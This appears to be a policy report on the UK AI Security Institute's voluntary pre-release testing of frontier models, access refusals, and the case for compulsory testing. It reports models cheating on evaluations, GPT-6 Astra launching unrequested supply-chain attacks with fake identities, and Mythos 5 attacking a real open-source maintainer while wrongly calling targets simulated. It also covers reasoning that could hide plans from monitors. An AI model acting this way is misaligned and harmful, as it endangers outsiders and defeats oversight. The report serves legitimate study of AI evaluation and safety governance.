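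Developers also have reasons to prefer a few trusted testers to many compulsory ones. Granados Hernández warned that competing national standards could leave them with a patchwork of overlapping evaluations. Araujo and colleagues pointed out that developers might not want sensitive data about their models to circulate among several governments. If every country demanded its own tests, developers might resist all of them, including Britain's. Governments could reduce this problem by accepting one another's results, whether the tests were voluntary or compulsory.

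The EU is a partial counterexample. It hosts few frontier developers, yet its AI Act obliges the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU has leverage because companies don't want to lose access to its market. Britain's market is smaller, but Google DeepMind is based in London, and Sunak claimed that all the leading AI companies had chosen Britain for their European headquarters. British courts could put pressure on those offices, but would struggle to obtain a model held on American servers if the US government objected. The White House has already tried to delay British testing under the voluntary system.

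None of this explains why the United States chose voluntary access, since it has jurisdiction over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Congress could require them to submit models for testing. President Trump's stated worry was that government would slow innovation.

### Leaving regulation to other agencies

Araujo and colleagues suggest that an institute is in a better position to collaborate with companies if other agencies do the regulating. It could then concentrate on the science of testing, advise the regulators on what it finds, and avoid the bureaucracy and political disputes that come with power over an important industry. In 2024, they thought it quite likely that most countries' institutes should not take on regulatory responsibilities. The institutes were at most a year old at the time, so this view was based more on reasoning about their design than on their results.

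The study also records two warnings about this closeness. It could lead to regulatory capture, especially when oversight rests on commitments that began in the private sector, and a voluntary relationship may reduce the appetite for effective regulation. Araujo and colleagues suggest that transparency would help with both, but the published agreements give little detail on when an institute may release its findings.

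The second warning is also a problem for partnership itself, because the threat of stricter rules probably helps keep companies cooperating. If ministers conclude from successful voluntary tests that they don't need a law, that threat fades. A government could maintain the threat by preparing a law, but developers may stop believing it if the law is never passed.

Araujo and colleagues accept that putting technical expertise and regulation in one agency could also make the rules more technically sound and bring outside experts into the process more easily. Their case for separating the two depends on another agency being able to act on what the institute finds, but Britain may have no regulator with the power to intervene while a model is still in the laboratory.

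## What has voluntary testing found and changed?

UK AISI began testing models before their release in the winter of 2023–24, according to its index of its posts. Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI was getting early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Voluntary access has therefore produced a good deal of testing, but its effect on what developers release is much harder to trace.

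### How one evaluation runs

The developer first supplies the model, often in a form the public never gets. For tests of hacking ability, it lets testers switch off its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests or actions. UK AISI got more access when it tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. OpenAI supplied "helpful-only" versions, which are built not to refuse dangerous requests, and let the testers read the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger.

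The testers then set tasks whose results they can check. UK AISI has 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. To test longer attacks, it builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out many steps in a row. The institute runs each range several times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

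Testers also limit how much computing a model may use, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A low limit can make a model look weaker than it is. UK AISI has used limits from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range, the results kept improving up to the highest limit, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

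Staff also have to read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did, because a model may reach the right answer by a shortcut. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

Either the developer or the institute may publish the results. OpenAI included some of UK AISI's findings in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model on 3 September. The institute had studied whether people could supervise Astra by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra followed instructions about how to write that reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematical problems without writing any reasoning. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing.

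UK AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors. It had limited time and did not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI published these limits next to the results, so readers could see what the testers had not done when the model went on sale.

The institute published its own results on a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 1 December. OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, and the Prime Minister had seen the findings before the public. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released version had stricter safeguards.

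### Simulated attacks on company networks

The British and American institutes ran their first published joint tests in late 2024, under an agreement on joint testing they had signed that April. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. UK AISI published accounts of the tests on 19 November and 18 December.

According to The Decoder, UK AISI found no model that could solve its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

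These short tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intruder has to combine many. UK AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that runs from first exploring a company's network to controlling all of it. The institute estimated that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, though it averaged 22 across its attempts, against 16 for the next best model. It failed a second test, which simulates industrial control systems like those in power plants.

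A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones twice as often and was the first model to complete the second range, Cooling Tower. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so a test result may go out of date without a change in the product's name.

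UK AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run they finished.

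| Model | Range | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
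| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That cost would be a small obstacle for a criminal who had the same model without safeguards.

But the network was easier to attack than a well-defended company's. It had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team watching for intruders, and UK AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers had intended, though no login details. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, if that model started from the same position, because it failed every time.

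### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

The ranges measure what a model can do when testers tell it to attack. In September UK AISI published a test of whether models attack targets that are off limits. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install, against such targets in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

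The tests took place in a simulation, and the testers had switched off Astra's hacking classifiers. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. Even after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

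These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's system card, which described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings could be correct, because ordinary programming gives a model few reasons to attack anyone. UK AISI also counted completed attacks, so its figure probably reflects skill as well as willingness. A weaker model might try just as often and fail. However, the institute also reported that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate than the older models.

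UK AISI's main caveat was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. UK AISI still thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. Outside testing was useful because UK AISI asked a different question than the developer did and got a less reassuring answer. UK AISI tested the model before its release, but the public learned the result 25 days after the release.

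### The Mythos 5 incident

UK AISI had reason to build that simulation, because one of its own tests had reached real people in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, which compared an existing cyber range with a new one using seven models and 122 runs in total. The testers had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers and deliberately left internet access open so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would.

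On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent, a model working by itself over many steps, had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped all related evaluations, switched off internal access to the most capable models and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then the unauthorised activity had lasted up to three days.

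A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

The worst sequence began after Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by the intended methods. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 found that a machine in the simulated network regularly connected to GitHub, and it wrongly treated an outsider's project there as part of its target. It submitted malicious code to the project. When the volunteer maintainer refused the code, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to vouch for it. The maintainer refused again, and the session ran out of time.

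The agent also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. A member of the public opened the suspicious code, but in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

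The institute accepted part of the blame. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring that could step in during a run. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. UK AISI also wrote that it had been too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access as models improved. These errors made the incident possible but don't fully explain it, because Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in some runs with correct instructions.

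UK AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it. It said it would work with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on an independent review whose scope the two had not yet agreed. It also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour that staff might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

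Legal powers over developers would not have prevented any of this, because Anthropic had supplied the model willingly and the institute chose the test conditions itself. A body that could compel access would hold more powerful models with their safeguards removed, so it would need controls on its own laboratory that are at least as strict.

### What the October reviews found

On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Anthropic replayed the transcript of the incident many times from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

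Anthropic then edited the model's own notes. When researchers added a warning before the attack began that the model's actions could harm real people, the share of replays with an attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it had clear evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic called the effect "momentum", because the model's notes about its earlier steps made the plan look already approved.

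UK AISI researchers found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. The model often acknowledged that an attack would do harm and went ahead anyway. In its written reasoning, it frequently concluded, wrongly, that the targets were simulated.

The two results may differ because of when and how the researchers gave the warning. A warning in the model's notes before it has a plan could work better than a correction after it has one. Restricting what the model can reach is safer than relying on telling it which people are real.

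The false reasoning also makes supervision harder, because some safety systems read a model's reasoning to detect harmful plans, and reasoning that calls a real victim imaginary can make an attack look harmless. Anthropic described the social engineering, which used false identities to manipulate the maintainer, as a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its internal evaluations. It also said that the model had stayed focused on its assigned task and had not pursued goals of its own, and that the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models would have flagged the behaviour.

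### What changed afterwards

The clearest cases of a developer acting on an institute's findings date from 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to Whittaker.

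UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping with biological weapons. In response, OpenAI changed the products, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its classifiers. Both institutes also tested several versions of the filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic changed the design of the filters and improved particular ones.

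These accounts come from companies with an interest in showing that cooperation works, though the claim of a fix within one day is specific. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team understand the system, but the team later attacked the released version, so the published fix protected a product that people could already use.

UK AISI's own figures also suggest that safeguards improved. In December 2025 the institute reported that the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests, had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. It could still get around the protections of every system it had tested. Developers also run their own tests and learn from real attacks, so the institutes deserve only part of the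 credit.

Releases that an institute's finding altered or delayed are harder to find. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but Kumari attributes this to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, which the company itself knew about. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August until it met stricter controls. In the system card, the company said those controls were a response to the hacking of Hugging Face and to its own judgement that Astra might have reached its highest level of hacking ability. The US government interrupted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June, but it did so through export controls, which it lifted by the end of the month.

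In other cases, the developer made no visible change. UK AISI's index describes the joint tests of 2024 without mentioning any change to either model. Astra was already on sale when the institute published its finding on supply-chain attacks. OpenAI may have had good reason to leave the model unchanged, since its standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but outsiders can't tell whether it made private changes.

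Some results led people other than developers to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that after the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to fix weaknesses within hours and to take old systems offline if they could not monitor or update them properly. The Mythos 5 incident led UK AISI itself to promise real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and to run the Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

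### What private results leave unknown

Nobody outside the institutes and the companies can work out how often testing leads to a change, because they would need to know how many models were tested, how many serious findings there were and what the developer did about each one. The public mostly sees cases that an institute or a company chose to publish, and a company is more likely to write about a flaw it has fixed than one it decided to tolerate.

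Google DeepMind is the most obvious gap in the published results. Narayan listed it among the developers that provide early access, and it has a research agreement with UK AISI. Yet as of late October 2026, no title in the institute's index of posts named a Gemini model. The tests may have found little, or the results may have appeared in Google's own documents or stayed private.

The effect of testing on release decisions is equally unclear. An institute could privately persuade a company to wait a week or strengthen a filter, and both sides might prefer not to disclose it. The lack of publicly reported delays therefore doesn't prove that testing never causes any. For GPT-6 Astra, it would help to know whether UK AISI had finished analysing the simulated attacks before 3 September and whether OpenAI had seen the results when it released the model.

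Some of this secrecy is justified, because attackers could use an unrepaired weakness if an institute described it in public. But the institute could disclose that it had tested a model, which version it tested, how long it had and whether the developer had changed anything, without explaining how to break the model. OpenAI's system card already gives some of this information for Astra, including the tests that UK AISI could not complete.

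## What happens when access is refused or delayed?

UK AISI ran out of time to finish testing GPT-6 Astra, but it did get the model before the public did. Other models reached the institute late or not at all. Developers were responsible for this in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the US government intervened twice, against foreign users in June and over British testers in September.

### The Bletchley promise

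At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Sunak announced that leading developers and governments would work together to test new models before release. The AI Safety Newsletter, summarising a Politico investigation, reported that by the following spring Google DeepMind was the only one of the four major developers to have shared a model with UK AISI before releasing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it.

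Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His answer showed that the promise was loose enough for a company to work only with the Americans and still claim to be working with governments.

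UK AISI could only keep asking for access or test the public version of a model once customers were using it. The number of refusals may be slightly wrong, because Politico relied partly on unnamed sources and tests of unreleased models are often confidential.

The dispute eased without a law. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and by December it and the British institute had jointly tested a model from each company before its release. The American relationship that Clegg preferred may therefore have helped Britain get access too. But Meta was not among the developers that Narayan listed in July 2026 as giving UK AISI early access.

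### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had been the cooperative company in 2024, but a year later it came under criticism. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about safety testing. PauseAI is not a neutral source, since it campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful models, but the dates are easy to check. In early April, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card, which describes a model and its safety tests, because the release was experimental.

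Journalists then asked whether either government institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini, but it did not answer, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). The model's first safety report came out almost a month after the release and did not mention outside testers.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking international safety pledges. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the company replied that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI". The reply did not include the date of the British test, but Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March.

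UK AISI tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but too late to influence the version released to the public in March. Google may have seen this as testing during development, since it still called the model experimental. That label made little difference to users, who could already use the model however they liked.

Google's silence in April is easier to call a breach than its delay in giving access. The voluntary commitments it signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 included explaining any part governments played in its testing, but they did not clearly entitle UK AISI to receive every model before release. The parliamentarians had no way to enforce the commitments. Google faced no penalty beyond the bad publicity, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind and UK AISI signed their research agreement.

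### The export controls of June 2026

By 2026 UK AISI's access had improved greatly. The institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the model was announced in April, according to The Star. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But on 12 June the US government had cut off foreign access to the newest versions of both models.

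That spring the White House had already asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos further, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials apparently feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong hands, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for general use in the same class as Mythos 5. Three days later the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to cut off all foreigners, in America or abroad, from both models. He used export controls, the rules by which a government restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think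 tank RUSI.

A peer said in the Lords debate that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). American customers lost access too, although the rule was about foreigners.

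The department cited an undisclosed national security concern. The senators wrote that officials later described it as a narrow jailbreak finding. Security experts protested in an open letter that the ban took a tool away from defenders. They accepted that the models could find software weaknesses and write working attacks, but pointed out that other models, including a Chinese one, could do so too, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

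Anthropic and the department negotiated in private for eighteen days. On 26 June a set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls completely. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) gives 1 July as the date the controls ended and cites legal commentators who considered this the first use of export controls against a live AI service.

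As worded, the directive also covered the British officials at UK AISI. It is unclear whether the department made an exception for them or whether they were using the models that month. The directive did not affect their tests before release, and the institute was running Mythos 5 again in July, when the model attacked real people during an evaluation. But an institute also needs access after release, to check whether a repair works or to investigate a new weakness. With one letter to a company, the US government could block that work for eighteen days. British ministers had no formal part in the negotiations. RUSI reports that European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in June but did not discuss the directive.

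### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners in its Project Glasswing programme. The model has relaxed safeguards, and the partners use it to find security flaws. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays a Financial Times report that the company had declined to give the model to UK AISI although similar American organisations had received it. Kelly calls this the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. That is true since regular testing began in late 2024, but the institute seems to have had no early access to Claude 3 either.

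Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report published in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

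This refusal left UK AISI worse off than the refusals of 2024. The institute could test Claude 3 after release like any other customer, but it could not do this with Mythos 5.1, which was not on general sale. A developer is likely to sell a model to fewer people if it considers the model more dangerous, which makes outside testers more dependent on the developer's permission.

### De Zoete's letter to Parliament

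Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee, probably the Business and Trade Committee. Its chair, Liam Byrne, had written to him on 7 September to complain about the delay in arranging a meeting, and wanted an answer by the 15th (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

De Zoete wrote that UK AISI still had strong relationships with all the leading developers and early access to some of the world's most capable models, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek account of Politico's reporting. His example was GPT-6 Astra, which the institute had tested before its release on 3 September. Mint quotes his claim that these relationships let the institute test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps".

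The example is accurate, and it shows that UK AISI had not lost all access. But tests of Astra cannot replace tests of Mythos 5.1, because the two companies' models can behave very differently. In the institute's laboratory that summer, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester with one company's model can estimate roughly how capable other companies' models are likely to be, but learns much less about how they will behave.

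### The White House request

Members of Parliament learned a probable reason for the refusal from the press. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

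A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model. That description could be accurate if American agencies tested GPT-6 Astra before the British did. But Bloomberg reported a change of policy. The change may have been in the delay rather than the order of testing, if American officials had previously finished early enough to leave Britain time to test before a launch.

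Asking an institute to wait can have the same effect as refusing it access, as it did when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 before Britain's turn to test it. Executive Order 14409 allows for a similar queue, in which UK AISI would have to test in the time left after the American review.

As far as anyone has reported, the White House did not issue a legal order. But according to enikos.gr, the companies had to choose between withholding models from UK AISI and annoying the Trump administration. Anthropic had particular reason to take a request seriously because the same government had shut down its two newest models three months earlier. After the June directive, RUSI had warned that governments can also require companies to provide what they offer voluntarily.

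LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's decision to the request. This is likely, because Anthropic mentioned coordination with the government on launch day. But the published accounts do not date the request, and Politico revealed it more than three weeks after the launch. Anthropic declined to comment and may have had reasons of its own. UK AISI's accident with Mythos 5 in July could have made Anthropic or American officials more cautious, though the official who spoke to Politico did not mention it.

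The news broke the same week that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed at the United Nations that the institute take a leading role in AI safety. British officials played down the effect and said that UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies. OpenAI declined to comment, and it is unclear from the sources whether it withheld any model.

### How access came back

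The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request after lobbying by Narayan. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen) reports that American developers could again give Britain early access without going against the administration. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), The Telegraph listed Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers whose unreleased models Britain would see, so the original request may have covered more than the two companies Politico named.

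Narayan confirmed the change in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. Infosecurity Magazine reported him as saying that UK AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had already announced that model at the end of September, so this shows renewed access but not necessarily access before launch. Better evidence of access before launch came in December, when OpenAI confirmed that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

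It is less clear whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. When the institute announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, it said it planned further tests with other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It could have made that plan whether it already had Anthropic's model or was still waiting for it.

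Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles III, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was still very confident that the institute could test the latest generation of models. The press reports mention no written guarantee, and the White House, which dropped its request within weeks, could presumably make it again just as quickly.

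| Case | Who held back access | Reason given | What UK AISI could do | How it ended | Could a UK law have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, 2024 | The companies | Hard to implement (Anthropic); too many jurisdictions (Meta) | Keep asking; test the public versions | OpenAI and Anthropic gave early access by the end of the year | Yes, though hard to enforce abroad |
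| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Google, until after release | None for the delay; it called the release experimental | Test after release | No penalty; a research agreement in December | Yes, if it set a deadline |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US Department of Commerce, by legal order | National security; later, a jailbreak | Rely on tests done before release | The department lifted the controls after 18 days | No |
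| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic, probably because of a White House request | Anthropic gave none; the US wanted to test first | Test other developers' models | The US dropped the request by 12 October; unclear whether UK AISI got the model | Probably not |

### What a British law could have changed

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) consider the institute highly effective but warn that its way of working, which relies on developers' goodwill, has been under threat. Ministers have been considering compulsory testing, which would help in only some of these cases.

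Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case where a law would have worked. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the model was free for anyone to use, and no foreign government is known to have objected to a British test. The law would have needed to set a deadline for giving the institute access, because without one the company could have complied by sending the model in April. It would also have needed to cover releases labelled experimental, or a developer could have used that label to avoid the duty.

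A law could also have dealt with the refusals of 2024. Clark's complaint that testing was difficult to implement would have led to negotiation over dates and procedures, and Meta could not have chosen the American institute instead. The law would have been difficult to enforce in California, but all three companies had business in Britain to protect, so a fine or a restriction on sales might have been enough to make them comply.

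Neither remedy would have worked in June 2026. Anthropic was under an American order with immediate effect, so a British duty to hand over Fable 5 would have required it to break its own country's law. Companies in that position usually obey the government that can do them more harm. Parliament could have fined Anthropic for not complying, but that would have punished it for a decision made in Washington.

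The September case is harder to classify because the White House only made a request. Under a British statute, Anthropic could have replied that it had a legal obligation to UK AISI, which would have been a stronger reason to refuse than goodwill. That reason might not have held for long, since the administration could have turned its request into an export control, as it did in June. A British law that applied only to models on sale in Britain would also not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations.

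A University of Surrey white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommends that Britain negotiate access guarantees with other states rather than depend on commercial contracts. The paper is about the use of AI in critical infrastructure, but the idea suits testers too. A guarantee could let American agencies test first and then reserve a fixed number of days for UK AISI before launch. That would meet the official's stated concern about securing US systems, and any breach would be visible. The guarantee would be hard to enforce, however, because Britain would have no court in which to make the US government comply.

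Researchers at the Oxford Martin School told MPs in July 2026 that Britain's access to American models rests on commercial relationships that others can alter or withdraw. To reduce this dependence, they proposed that Britain develop advanced AI with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). This would take years and a great deal of money, and it would give UK AISI secure access only to the models those countries built together. The institute would still need permission from American companies, and in practice from the US government, to test the models that most people in Britain use.

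## Can an institute criticise developers whose goodwill it needs?

UK AISI needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, then writes reports that can embarrass that developer. The journalist Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Araujo and colleagues recorded a concern in 2024 about "detrimental incentives" for officials who work closely with companies. Writing that incentive out as a calculation makes it easier to test against what the institutes have published.

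### The cost of publishing

Suppose an institute finds a serious flaw in a developer's model, and publishing the finding would have public value b. The developer may respond by ending access, with probability p, and the institute would then lose all its future tests of that developer's models, which are worth V. The expected loss from publishing is pV, so an institute that weighs only these factors publishes only if b is greater than pV.

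V can be large because the tests repeat. Suppose a test today is worth 1 and each later test counts for 0.9 of the one before, since later benefits are less certain. V is then 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9. If p is 0.2, the institute holds back any finding worth less than 1.8 tests. If p is 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.45. If the law guarantees access, p is zero and the institute publishes anything of value to the public.

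These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured p or V. But the calculation doesn't assume that anyone at the institute is corrupt or timid. Officials who cared only about the public would hold back the same findings, because future tests have public value too. They only have to believe that the developer might react, even if it never threatens anyone.

The loss of access need not be permanent either. The refusals of 2024 and 2026 ended within months, so a more realistic penalty may be losing the next three tests, worth about 2.4 in total. The table gives the value below which an institute would withhold a finding.

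| Chance that the developer ends access | Access ends for good | Access ends for three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 0 (compelled access) | 0 | 0 |

An institute can also publish a finding without naming the company. Suppose this keeps half the public value and provokes no reaction. With p at 0.2 and a permanent loss of access, the institute would name the company only if the finding were worth more than 3.6, and would publish the rest anonymously. The public would then see findings worth less than 1.8, which the institute would otherwise have hidden, but would no longer learn which company was involved in findings worth between 1.8 and 3.6, which the institute would otherwise have published in full.

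### What a developer loses by leaving

A developer is less likely to shut out UK AISI because doing so would hurt the developer too. Journalists would ask what it was hiding, as they did when Google said nothing about outside tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would also lose testers who can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and it would annoy a government that writes laws and buys software.

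Some developers have also made it harder for themselves to leave. On 30 November 2026 Amodei urged American lawmakers to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic had become a listed company two weeks earlier. Because Amodei has publicly asked for such a law and now answers to shareholders, he would find it awkward to drop a government tester over one bad report.

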